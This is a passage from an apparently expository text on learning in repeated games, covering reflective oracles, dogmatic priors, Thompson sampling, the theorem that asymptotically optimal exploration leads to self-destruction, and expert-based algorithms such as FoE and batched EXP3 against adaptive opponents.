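The construction first puts all possible queries in a fixed order. A candidate at stage k gives an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). Each stage has finitely many candidates, and a program can test each one in finite time. The test runs every program named in the first k queries for k steps and uses the candidate to answer the program's own queries. If a program needs more steps or makes a query beyond the first k, the test counts it as giving no output. The test also slightly reduces the probability of each answer to allow for rounding. It therefore never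 overestimates the probability of an output. A candidate fails if some program's estimated probability of outputting 1 is already above the query's threshold but the candidate does not answer 1 with certainty, or if it breaks the corresponding rule for 0.

A candidate that answers the contrary program's query with 1 three quarters of the time may pass the first few stages, because the program has not had time to finish. Once the program finishes within k steps, the test detects that the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The rules then require the answer 0 every time, so the candidate fails. Only candidates that answer 1 exactly or very nearly half the time pass the later stages.

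When a candidate passes, the algorithm moves to the next stage by adding one query and adjusting the earlier answers by at most half a rounding step. If no continuation passes, it goes back and tries another candidate. It can't run out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass the test at every stage. The algorithm returns to each stage only finitely often, so its answers to the first k queries converge for every k, and in the limit they form a reflective oracle.

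The algorithm gives no signal when an answer has settled, and it is far too slow to use. At stage 10 there are ten queries with 1,025 possible values each, or about 10³⁰ candidates. But it does limit how uncomputable the agents are, because with this oracle the action probabilities of every policy in the reflective class, including the Bayes-optimal policies, are limit-computable. AIXI is not limit-computable because its estimates may keep switching between two equally good actions. A reflective agent in the same position randomises, and its probability of choosing each action converges along with the oracle's other answers.

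Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt. Suppose one could. It could then work out when the search for the limit-computable oracle had brought an answer close enough to its final value, because "will this answer ever change by more than a given amount?" is a question about whether a program halts. Another program could therefore calculate the oracle's answer about itself, without querying the oracle, and do the opposite. Its output would be completely determined, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which contradicts the program doing the opposite. A reflective oracle can report what programs output without revealing whether they halt because its answers about programs that never finish are arbitrary. If it answers 1, the program may output 1 or run forever.

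### Which premise of the impossibility theorems fails

Nachbar's theorem shows that, in games such as matching pennies, no set of policies can be learnable and consistent and also satisfy CS. The reflective class is learnable because ζ dominates every policy in it, and consistent because it contains optimal replies. It is also closed under relabelling of moves, so it contains the evil twin of each of its policies. The theorem therefore implies that the class fails the remaining part of CS.

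That part requires every randomising policy to have a deterministic counterpart that uses only moves the randomising policy makes with some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition purity, and they give an example of a policy with no such counterpart. The policy is defined using a list of all programs, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, it uses the oracle to check whether Tₜ is more likely to output 1 than 0 after the current history. It plays 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If Tₜ is deterministic, the policy always differs from it in round t. So every deterministic policy in the class eventually makes a move that this policy has zero probability of making.

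The policy is itself on the list, so when its own turn comes, it is in the same position as the contrary program, and the oracle makes it toss a fair coin. The coin toss lets the class contain so many policies of this kind without contradiction. It also explains why Nachbar's argument fails here, since that argument requires a deterministic policy that is optimal for the player's belief. In a game like matching pennies, the reflective class contains optimal policies, but none of them is deterministic.

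The reflective class excludes some deterministic policies because a program with this oracle can't compute them, not because they are implausible. One might object that a player has no reason to rule out a deterministic policy while considering a randomising one that could behave in exactly the same way. The exclusion is consistent as a claim about ideal agents, but it makes the players' beliefs depend on the tools they reason with.

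Foster and Young's theorem fails to apply for a different reason. Almost every draw of their random payoffs gives a table that no program can compute, even with access to a fixed oracle, so no player in the reflective class could have those payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem by excluding the games it covers. Whether this restriction is serious depends on whether one thinks of actual payoffs as arbitrary real numbers or as quantities that a finite procedure could specify.

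Exact ties can arise in the games that remain because the mixture includes programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle assigns the probability they leave over. Suppose that, in some round of matching pennies, the programs that halt contribute 0.49 to the probability of heads and 0.48 to that of tails, and the other 0.03 belongs to programs that never halt. The oracle can add 0.01 to heads and 0.02 to tails, making both exactly one half. A player who cares only about the current round is then indifferent. The tie arises because the oracle's answers must be consistent with the behaviour of all the players at once.

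### Does the shared oracle choose the equilibrium?

Every player in these results consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it. If the oracle already contains a consistent account of how everyone behaves, the players may seem to have been given what they were supposed to learn.

The objection is right about players who know each other's programs. In the earlier example, two players want to meet, but one prefers the café and the other the park. The game has three equilibria: both go to the café, both go to the park, or each goes to its own favourite place with probability 3/4. Each equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracles, so the players' shared oracle determines which one they play. Suppose instead that the player who prefers the café had an oracle in which both go to the café, and the other player had one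 in which both go to the park. Each would choose optimally according to its own oracle, and they would miss each other while both were certain of meeting.

The oracle does not reveal which program the other player is running, so players who don't know each other's policies have to learn them. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, suppose each player puts 99% of its prior on the other defecting permanently and spreads the remaining 1% over the whole reflective class. Defecting is then worth at least 0.99 · 10 = 9.9. Cooperating in the current round is worth at most 0.99 · 9 + 0.01 · 40 = 9.31, even if every other policy in the class yielded the maximum of 4 in every round. Both players defect, as each expected, so the weight on permanent defection never falls and they defect forever.

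If the players instead put the 99% on π_∞, which cooperates until the other player defects, cooperating is worth at least 0.99 · 30 = 29.7, while defecting is worth at most 0.99 · 13 + 0.01 · 40 = 13.27. Both players therefore cooperate forever. Permanent defection and π_∞ are computable, so they belong to the class whichever oracle the players share. In this game, the priors therefore determine the equilibrium, and the choice of oracle does not affect it.

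The shared oracle matters when players are indifferent, and therefore in every game whose equilibria are mixed. When a mismatcher is indifferent between heads and tails, it shows heads with the probability that the oracle gives to the corresponding answer. The matcher can learn this policy because the programs in its model class consult the same oracle. With a different oracle, its class might not contain the mismatcher's policy. Every policy is computable with some reflective oracle, because when a program never finishes, an oracle can complete it in any way. But a single oracle covers only countably many policies. The classes for different oracles all include the computable policies. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether these classes share any others.

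The players share a set of probabilities but not the outcomes of the tosses. Each call to the oracle uses independent randomness, so two players can't both act on one public signal from it, as drivers do at a traffic light. They can only agree on how likely each of them is to make each move.

Wyeth and colleagues reply in part that an agent that uses an oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings has an obvious reason to use only one oracle. They add that the agent should still learn to predict an environment that contains no oracle, as long as the environment is in its model class. This is a good answer for an agent among ordinary computable systems, but it does not cover the disputed case, in which the other agents have their own oracles.

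Another reply is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which makes it at least distantly plausible that people reason about each other in a similar way. People have limited computing power, so any chain of thoughts about thoughts must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But limit-computability does not determine a unique oracle. The search depends on the order of the queries and on which continuation it tries first, so two agents who made these choices differently could arrive at different oracles, much as two AIXIs may have different reference computers.

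More speculatively, Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. A shared oracle is easiest to accept for copies of one program that run the same search, because they would approach the same oracle in the limit. For strangers, it amounts to agreeing before they meet on how to resolve every tie. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem already required each player's prior to include what the others do, and in games like matching pennies the players meet that requirement by sharing an oracle.

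Wyeth and colleagues ask whether reflective oracles are central among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem or only one of many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends reflective oracles to agents that model themselves and their environment as a single universe, using an oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture itself.

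## Why agents that do not know the game must explore

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If one of them shows heads and loses at matching pennies, it knows that tails would have won. An agent that doesn't know the rules learns only that it showed heads and received 0. It may not know that tails would have paid 1, or even that there is another player.

The reflective class still gives such an agent a grain of truth, because the class contains the whole game, including the other players, as a single environment. The agent therefore learns the value of its own behaviour. But its beliefs about the actions it avoids can be wrong about the rules of the game as well as about how the other players would respond, whereas in a known game they can be wrong only about the responses.

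### A prior that evidence never corrects

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can turn out. They take AIXI's mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε, and construct an environment that they call hell for anyone who departs from π. As long as the agent follows π, this environment produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first departure it pays 0 forever. The new prior gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture a weight of ε/2. (The weights of a universal prior need not sum to 1.)

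While the agent follows π, both components give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio between them, and the posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for hell and ε/(1 + ε) for the old mixture. If the agent departs from π, hell contributes nothing to its expected reward and the old mixture contributes at most 1, so

value of departing from π ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

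The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.1, it is about 91% sure that any departure leads to hell, and it values a departure at no more than 0.091. It could find out that this belief is false only by departing, which the belief makes look like a mistake. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

The dogmatic prior still predicts well. Every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, which is a twentieth when ε = 0.1, so the bound on total prediction error rises by only ln 20, or about 3. But the prior can greatly reduce the agent's rewards. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3 per step forever, when it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. An agent with a horizon of one step does not get stuck following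 π, because it expects almost no reward from doing so whenever π is about to guess wrong.

The construction also applies beyond AIXI. Leike adapts the proof to model classes that do not contain their own mixture, by giving each environment a hellish copy with a much larger weight.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference computers behind these priors are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. A Bayes-optimal agent can also give up exploring under a quite ordinary prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the case where action 1 always gives 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting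 step i.

With γ = 0.9, testing action 1 at step 0 has a value of at least 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875, which beats the 0.5 from never testing it. Suppose the agent tests it again at step 100 and receives 0. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and another test is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests action 1 again, even if that action starts to give reward at step 101. Action 1 could represent approaching another player who will begin to cooperate at an unknown time.

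### Two dogmatic players at matching pennies

Leike and colleagues use dogmatic priors to show that a grain of truth is not enough in an unknown game. Two agents play matching pennies, with α and β as the sides of the coin. Each sees only its own actions and rewards. The matcher repeats the sequence α, α, β forever, and the mismatcher always plays α.

| Round in the cycle | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Matcher's reward | Mismatcher's reward |
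|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | α | α | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | β | α | 0 | 1 |

The matcher earns 2/3 per round on average, and the mismatcher earns 1/3. Each agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so both estimates stay above some positive ε. One can then give each agent a dogmatic prior based on this ε and the policy it already follows, which makes that policy optimal for it. For example, with γ = 0.9, the mismatcher's true value moves between 0.30 and 0.37 over the cycle. If ε is 0.2, the mismatcher values a departure from its policy at no more than 0.17.

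Yet either agent could win every round, the matcher by playing α throughout and the mismatcher by playing β, β, α. Neither ever discovers this, and play never comes near equilibrium, in which both would randomise evenly.

The two players who followed suspicious tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma were also wrong about untried actions, but their play matched that of a Nash equilibrium. The other player could have responded to those actions as each of them expected. The dogmatic mismatcher believes that playing β leads to a reward of 0 forever, and no opponent could make that true. Anyone who tosses a coin at matching pennies wins half the rounds on average, whatever the other player does. An agent that knew the rules could not hold this belief.

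The example rules out any convergence theorem that covers all priors, including those with a grain of truth, but it doesn't show that Bayesian agents usually fail in unknown games. One can either restrict the prior, which requires a theory of reasonable priors that nobody has, or change how the agent acts on it.

### Optimality that does not depend on the prior

Changing how the agent acts calls for a standard that refers to the true environment. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

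E[V⋆(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)] → 0

as the history h grows, where the expectation runs over the histories that π and μ produce together. The difference in brackets is the agent's shortfall from the best value still attainable. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero with probability one, and weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of its average over time. The version in mean allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that the probability of making one at step t tends to zero.

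A deterministic policy cannot meet this standard in the class of all computable environments. An action might start to give reward no matter how long it has failed, so the agent has to keep testing it forever. If the tests come at fixed times, the agent definitely falls short at each of them. A randomising agent can avoid this. For example, if it tests at each step t with independent probability 1/t, it tests infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit, but the probability of a test at step t tends to zero as t grows.

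Cohen and colleagues explain that this simple schedule is still not good enough in general. Some events may be visible only once in every 2ᵗ steps, and an agent that explores at random moments may keep missing them. A plan may also need many steps in a row before it yields reward. So the agent has to use its models to choose its experiments.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method for choosing between two treatments of unknown quality. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to any countable class of environments. The agent updates its posterior like any mixture agent and repeats the following steps.

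1. Draw one model ρ at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, as if ρ were certainly true.
3. Update the weights on everything seen in the meantime, and return to step 1.

The agent shrinks the ε that defines this horizon towards zero over time. With γ = 0.9, it keeps each model for 22 steps when ε is 0.1, and for longer as ε falls. This gives a plan whose rewards come only after a delay enough time to produce them.

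A Bayes-optimal agent averages over its models before it acts, so a heavily weighted hell environment can determine its action at every step. A Thompson sampler acts on one model at a time. With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.1, one draw in eleven on average comes from the old mixture, and some of these draws lead the agent to depart from π. The first positive reward after a departure rules out the hell environment, and its weight drops to zero. The sampler also behaves differently from the Bayes-optimal agent in Cohen and colleagues' example with two actions. After a failed test at step k, a given draw leads to another test with probability at most 1/(k + 3), but the tests never stop because some weight always remains on a later start.

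Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every environment in the class. The proof depends on the models that keep some weight forever, which include the true environment μ. Nearly all draws eventually come from a finite set of these models. The agent keeps drawing each model in this set, and therefore following its optimal policy, with at least some fixed probability. Merging makes the models agree about the results of the agent's actual behaviour. Since that behaviour includes each of these policies with at least that probability, the models must also come to agree about each policy's value.

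Suppose the agent has drawn ρ, and the two models' values for these policies differ by at most δ. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in μ and ρ,

V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 2δ

The outer steps use the agreement between the models, and the middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. So the value of the agent's policy in the true environment is within 2δ of the best policy's value there, even if ρ is false.

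This kind of randomness can reduce the agent's reward. For example, an agent might face 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.95, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent has no idea which of the others pays 1. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and gives up 0.05 per step. A Thompson sampler always acts on a model in which another machine pays 1, so it tries about 50 worthless machines on average before it finds the right one, and plays each of them for a whole horizon.

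### Convergence in unknown games

Suppose now that all the agents in a game explore in this way. The theorem of Leike and colleagues on the grain of truth problem covers any computable game, even if no agent knows the rules. Each agent must follow a policy that belongs to the reflective class and is asymptotically optimal in mean for it. Then for every ε > 0 and every agent i,

P(V⋆(σᵢ, h) − V(πᵢ, σᵢ, h) < ε) → 1

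as the game goes on. In other words, the probability that agent i's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1.

Agent i's subjective environment σᵢ belongs to the class, so by the earlier results the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. A shortfall is never negative, so the probability that it is at least ε is at most its expected value divided by ε. If each agent's expected shortfall has fallen to 0.001, for example, each has at most a 2% probability of a shortfall of 0.05 or more. With two agents, the probability that both are playing 0.05-best responses is then at least 96%.

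Thompson samplers satisfy the theorem's conditions if their own policies belong to the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues show that this requires more of the prior than Bayes-optimal play does. The weights must sum to 1, and a program must be able to calculate them to any required accuracy. If the weights sum to less than 1, as AIXI's do, a draw may produce no model, and the agent gets stuck. The oracle can complete a missing probability in a forecast, but if it completed each weight separately, the weights might not sum to 1. With a suitable prior and a limit-computable oracle, the agents' policies are also limit-computable.

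Kalai and Lehrer's conditions on the game and on the independence of beliefs are unnecessary here. The game can be a single endless game in which no situation recurs, and an agent's prior can allow for collusion among the other agents.

The conclusion is also stronger in one respect, because it concerns the agents' policies and not only the play they produce. The two players who played suspicious tit for tat never tested each other. A Thompson sampler with their beliefs would draw suspicious tit for tat about one time in twenty. It would then cooperate and see whether the other player cooperated in return.

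However, the policies are best responses only after histories that actually occur. Leike and colleagues point out that the agents generally do not learn what would happen after other histories, so they may respond badly there. The equilibrium therefore need not be subgame perfect, unlike the one that reflective agents play when they know each other's programs. No method of learning could remove this limit, because an agent cannot learn about parts of a game it never encounters.

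The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can take very long. If a dogmatic prior puts all but a millionth of its weight on hell, a Thompson sampler needs a million draws on average to draw anything else, which takes 22 million steps at 22 steps per draw. A prior can also give most of its weight to the Bayesian mixture itself, which belongs to the class. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues note that the mixture's posterior weight never changes, so the sampler behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent most of the time.

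Nor does the theorem determine which equilibrium the agents approach, any more than Kalai and Lehrer's does.

### An agent that has ruined itself can still be optimal

The most serious reservation is about the definition of optimality. The shortfall compares the agent's value with the best value attainable from the current history, which includes all the agent's past mistakes.

Suppose an agent is playing the prisoner's dilemma, with γ = 0.9, against an opponent that has cooperated so far. The agent gives weight 0.9 to π_∞, which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever, and weight 0.1 to a player who always cooperates. If the opponent is in fact π_∞, the total discounted payoffs are as follows.

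| | Against π_∞ | Against an unconditional cooperator | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect from now on | 13 | 40 | 15.7 |

A Bayes-optimal agent cooperates forever. It never learns which opponent it has, but it earns 3 per round. A Thompson sampler has a one in ten chance on each draw of drawing the unconditional cooperator, and when it does, it defects for a whole horizon. As long as it cooperates, both models make the same predictions, so their weights do not change and the chance stays at one in ten. With probability one it eventually defects, on average in the tenth draw, which begins after about 200 rounds at 22 rounds per draw. From then on it can earn at most 1 per round.

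The agent earns that maximum by defecting in every later round, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. Its expected shortfall tends to zero because the chance that it has not yet ended the cooperation does too. The Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, fails the test in the environment where the opponent cooperates unconditionally, because it earns 3 per round when it could earn 4.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, and even has to explore all of them in case they contain hidden treasure.

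### The argument that exploration leads to destruction

Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They first prove that if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, carry out any given computable plan of fixed length in that situation infinitely often.

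Suppose the agent stops after n attempts. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until attempt n + 1 and gives a reward of 1 forever after that attempt. The agent's whole history is compatible with this environment, where it misses those rewards by stopping. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must be optimal in this one too, so it cannot stop after n attempts.

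If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. The theorem states that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself whatever it does, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

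They count Thompson sampling among the weakly optimal methods, although Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether it is one. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

The theorem applies to any event, including the other player ceasing to cooperate for good. Against π_∞, a single defection is certain to cause this, and the agent has the opportunity to defect in every round of cooperation. Strongly and weakly optimal agents will therefore both end the partnership with probability one. A Bayes-optimal agent has other faults, but it can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

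### Safer exploration when other agents punish mistakes

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the Bayes-optimal action but sometimes lets the mentor choose, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help, provided its horizon stays bounded and its prior gives some weight to the mentor's actual policy.

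A mentor who understands the other players will not provoke them just to experiment. But Mentee's own actions are still optimal only for its beliefs. In the example above, if it gave the unconditional cooperator a weight of more than 17/27 (about 0.63), it would expect more from defecting and would defect without asking the mentor, even if that belief was wrong. A stricter method, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to Kosoy, allows only actions that the mentor has already taken in the same state. It works in environments with finitely many visible states. When the other players learn, however, the state includes everything they remember, so the same state may never recur.

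Another approach is pessimism. Cohen and colleagues list several worst-case criteria from research on safe exploration, including one under which the agent maximises its lowest expected reward over all models that remain plausible. Such an agent copes well with punishment. It cooperates with π_∞ for as long as it considers π_∞ plausible, because defecting could bring its total down to 13. But pessimism makes the problem of dogmatic beliefs worse. A Bayes-optimal agent departs from π when it expects very little from following it, whereas a pessimist bases its choice on hell whenever hell is plausible at all. Two pessimists who start by defecting will also keep defecting if each thinks the other may be a permanent defector, since in the worst case each would lose 1 by testing cooperation and gain nothing.

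The remaining answer is to limit the guarantee to environments where agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the effect of past mistakes on expected value disappears over time. More exactly, the difference in expected value at step t between an agent that has behaved optimally all along and one that behaves as badly as possible until step t and optimally afterwards must tend to zero as t grows. They prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, which means that its average regret per step tends to zero. Regret is the total undiscounted reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start, so it includes losses from past mistakes. The theorem also requires the horizon to grow more slowly than the number of steps the agent has taken.

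Whether a game is recoverable depends on the other players and on the discount function. Tit for tat returns to cooperation after the agent cooperates once. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has just defected can still get a discounted average of 2.7 per round, compared with 3 if it had cooperated. This gap of 0.3 does not shrink with age, so the environment is not recoverable in the formal sense. If the horizon grows with age, the loss from the single bad round shrinks toward zero, and the environment becomes recoverable. Against π_∞, the environment is not recoverable under any discount function.

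An agent can be unforgiving without intending to punish. The mixture agent that weighed tit for tat against a coin defects forever once its partner has answered a cooperation with a single experimental defection, because it concludes that its partner's moves are random. A mixture agent with a small model class can therefore be as much of a trap as π_∞ for anyone experimenting on it. Thompson samplers over the reflective class may be more forgiving towards each other, because they keep drawing any model that retains some weight, including those in which cooperation yields more reward. But the convergence theorem does not establish this, since it would also be satisfied if they never cooperated again.

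## Agents that mix strategies instead of models of the world

A Thompson sampler still uses a model to choose its behaviour, so its guarantee holds only if its model class contains the true environment. An agent can avoid this requirement by using a collection of ready-made policies, called experts, instead of models. A master algorithm gives control to one expert at a time and evaluates it by the results.

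In pure prediction, where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, this change barely weakens the guarantee on the agent's loss. If the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, a Bayesian predictor's average loss over T rounds exceeds the true model's by at most 2√(ln(1/w)/T), where w is the true model's prior weight. Poland and Hutter note that the best master algorithms have nearly the same bound, with w as the weight of the expert that turns out best. For 16 equally weighted experts and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 0.033.

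The bound for experts holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary, but it only guarantees that the master will do about as well as the best expert. If all 16 experts play badly, the master may too. A mixture agent can work out a policy that nobody wrote down in advance, such as defecting once and then cooperating, whereas a master relies on what its experts already do.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

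The usual measure of a master's performance is its regret. Regret is the total that the best single action would have earned if played in every round against the other player's actual moves, minus the total the agent earned.

This measure gives the wrong answer against tit for tat. The payoffs used so far give these averages per round, excluding the opening round.

| Agent's behaviour | Earns | Best action against the same moves | Ordinary regret | Best constant action, with reactions | Policy regret |
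|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

An agent that minimises ordinary regret learns to defect, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that the comparison used to calculate regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player carries out another. An algorithm can even lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, permanent defection keeps tit for tat defecting, and cooperation earns nothing against a defector.

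They instead propose policy regret, which compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned from another sequence of actions, given how the opponent would have reacted. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. The first row of the table shows that it does not, because permanent cooperation has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 1 per round.

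Policy regret measures the right thing, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. Poland and Hutter illustrate this with an environment they call unfair. One expert always plays 0 and the other always plays 1. The agent loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, but after any change it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. A master has to try both experts to compare them, so it ends up losing 1 every round, although it would have lost nothing by following either expert from the start.

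Refusing to explore does not help in general. Arora and colleagues prove that for every player, some opponent causes policy regret proportional to the length of the game. They take an action y that the player chooses first with positive probability p. The opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and otherwise none. The player makes this first choice before it has seen anything it could learn from. Over T rounds, its expected loss is about pT, while repeating any other action would have incurred no loss. With two actions, one of them has a probability of at least one half, so the expected loss can be half a unit per round.

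Their other example is closer to a contest between learners. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for choosing among actions when the player sees only the result of the action it chose. The opponent runs the same calculations as EXP3 and sets the loss from each action to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. This drives the probabilities towards equality, so with two actions EXP3 loses about one half per round. A player who had stuck to either action would have had an average loss tending to zero.

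Because some mistakes can be neither avoided nor reversed, Poland and Hutter use a weaker standard, which compares the master with what an expert would achieve from the same situation and history. After the master has played 0, 0, 1 in the unfair environment, both experts would lose 1 per round from then on, so the master has no regret. Like asymptotic optimality, this standard takes past mistakes as given, so a master that has provoked the unforgiving π_∞ can satisfy it by defecting forever.

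### Judging experts over longer stretches

The weaker comparison does not by itself solve the problem with tit for tat, because defection still looks better in any single round. To address this, Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo proposed in 2004 that each expert stay in control for longer and longer stretches.

Suppose one expert always cooperates, the other always defects, and each stretch lasts b rounds. If the previous stretch ended in cooperation, the cooperator earns 3b against tit for tat and the defector earns b + 3. If it ended in defection, the cooperator earns 3(b − 1) and the defector b. In both cases the cooperator's lead is 2b − 3, which is −1 when b = 1 and positive when b ≥ 2. Opponents who take longer to forgive require longer stretches, and the master isn't given the required length in advance, so it has to keep lengthening them.

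De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm works with finitely many experts and becomes optimal in the limit, but they gave no rate of convergence. According to Arora and colleagues, De Farias and Megiddo's analysis also assumes that the agent can, at any point in the game, discover an action's true value by repeating it long enough. This assumption fails for both the unfair environment and π_∞.

Arora and colleagues give a rate for opponents with bounded memory, whose reactions depend only on the agent's last m actions. Their method takes any standard algorithm and makes it repeat each action for a batch of b rounds, after which the algorithm sees only the average loss. At most m rounds at the start of a batch still reflect the previous action. In the remaining rounds the opponent reacts as if the agent had always played the current one. If the original algorithm has an ordinary regret of at most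 R(J) after J decisions, and b is larger than m, then the policy regret after T rounds is at most

b · R(T/b) + Tm/b + b

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k), and the best batch length grows as T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Tit for tat depends only on the other player's last move, so m = 1. For a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Arora and colleagues' formula sets the batch length b at about 47, and the bound is about 42,700 when losses lie between 0 and 1. On the payoff scale used here, that is 0.17 per round. Batched EXP3's expected payoff is therefore at least 2.83 per round, compared with 3 for permanent cooperation. The algorithm doesn't use a model of tit for tat, and it doesn't need the value of m as long as b is larger than m.

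The assumption of bounded memory excludes many of the opponents that matter most here. It covers a player who estimates the agent's habits from the last three rounds, but not one who tallies all past moves, as in fictitious play. The impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers all opponents with unbounded memory, so an agent could still do well against some of them. The guarantee for bounded memory is also modest, because it compares the agent only with constant actions or, in an extension, with sequences of actions that switch a limited number of times.

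### FoE step by step

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, combine growing stretches with the weaker kind of regret. Their algorithm, FoE (Follow or Explore), allows any policy as an expert and sets no limit on the opponent's memory. For n experts with equal prior weights, it does the following in each stretch τ.

1. It decides at random whether to explore, with probability τ^(−1/4).
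2. If it explores, it picks an expert uniformly at random and leaves it in control for τ^(1/8) rounds, rounded down. It then multiplies the expert's total loss by n/τ^(−1/4) and adds the result to that expert's record.
3. If it does not explore, it multiplies each expert's record by the learning rate τ^(−3/4) and subtracts a fresh random number, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expert with the lowest result gets control for the same number of rounds, and the records stay as they are.

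The multiplication in step 2 corrects for how rarely FoE tests each expert. In stretch 256 it explores with probability 1/4, so with two experts it tests each one with probability 1/8. Multiplying each observed loss by 8 makes the recorded losses correct on average.

The rule in step 3 is called Follow the Perturbed Leader. The random numbers keep an adversary from knowing which expert will play next, and the falling learning rate keeps a few early results from determining which expert FoE chooses. In stretch 10,000, the learning rate is 0.001. If one of two experts is then 1,000 units of loss behind, FoE still has about an 18% chance of choosing it when it does not explore.

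FoE learns only from what it observes during its exploratory stretches, and it updates only the record of the expert in control. After defecting, for example, the agent doesn't know how a tit for tat player would have responded if it had cooperated. Poland and Hutter therefore treat the problem as one in which only the chosen expert's result is visible, even if the agent can see all the other player's moves.

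One example is play against tit for tat with two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each of the first 255 stretches lasts one round, and defection gains an average of 1 per stretch over cooperation in the records. From stretch 256 on, the stretches last two rounds, and cooperation gains 1 per stretch over defection. These gains balance after stretch 510, or 765 rounds, and cooperation then takes the lead. The stretches reach three rounds at stretch 6,561 and four at stretch 65,536.

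Poland and Hutter's theorem states that, for losses between 0 and 1, after T rounds

average loss of FoE ≤ average loss of expert i + O(n² · T^(−1/10))

for every expert i. The bound holds in expectation and also with probability 1 − T^(−2). The loss of expert i means what it would have lost if put in control during each stretch of the actual game. By this measure FoE does at least as well as the best expert in the long run, with probability one.

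The rate is very slow, since T has to grow by a factor of 1,024 to halve the bound. With 16 experts, n² is 256, so even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after 2^80 rounds. Other parameter choices bring the rate close to T^(−1/3) but make the constants much larger.

### Every program as an expert

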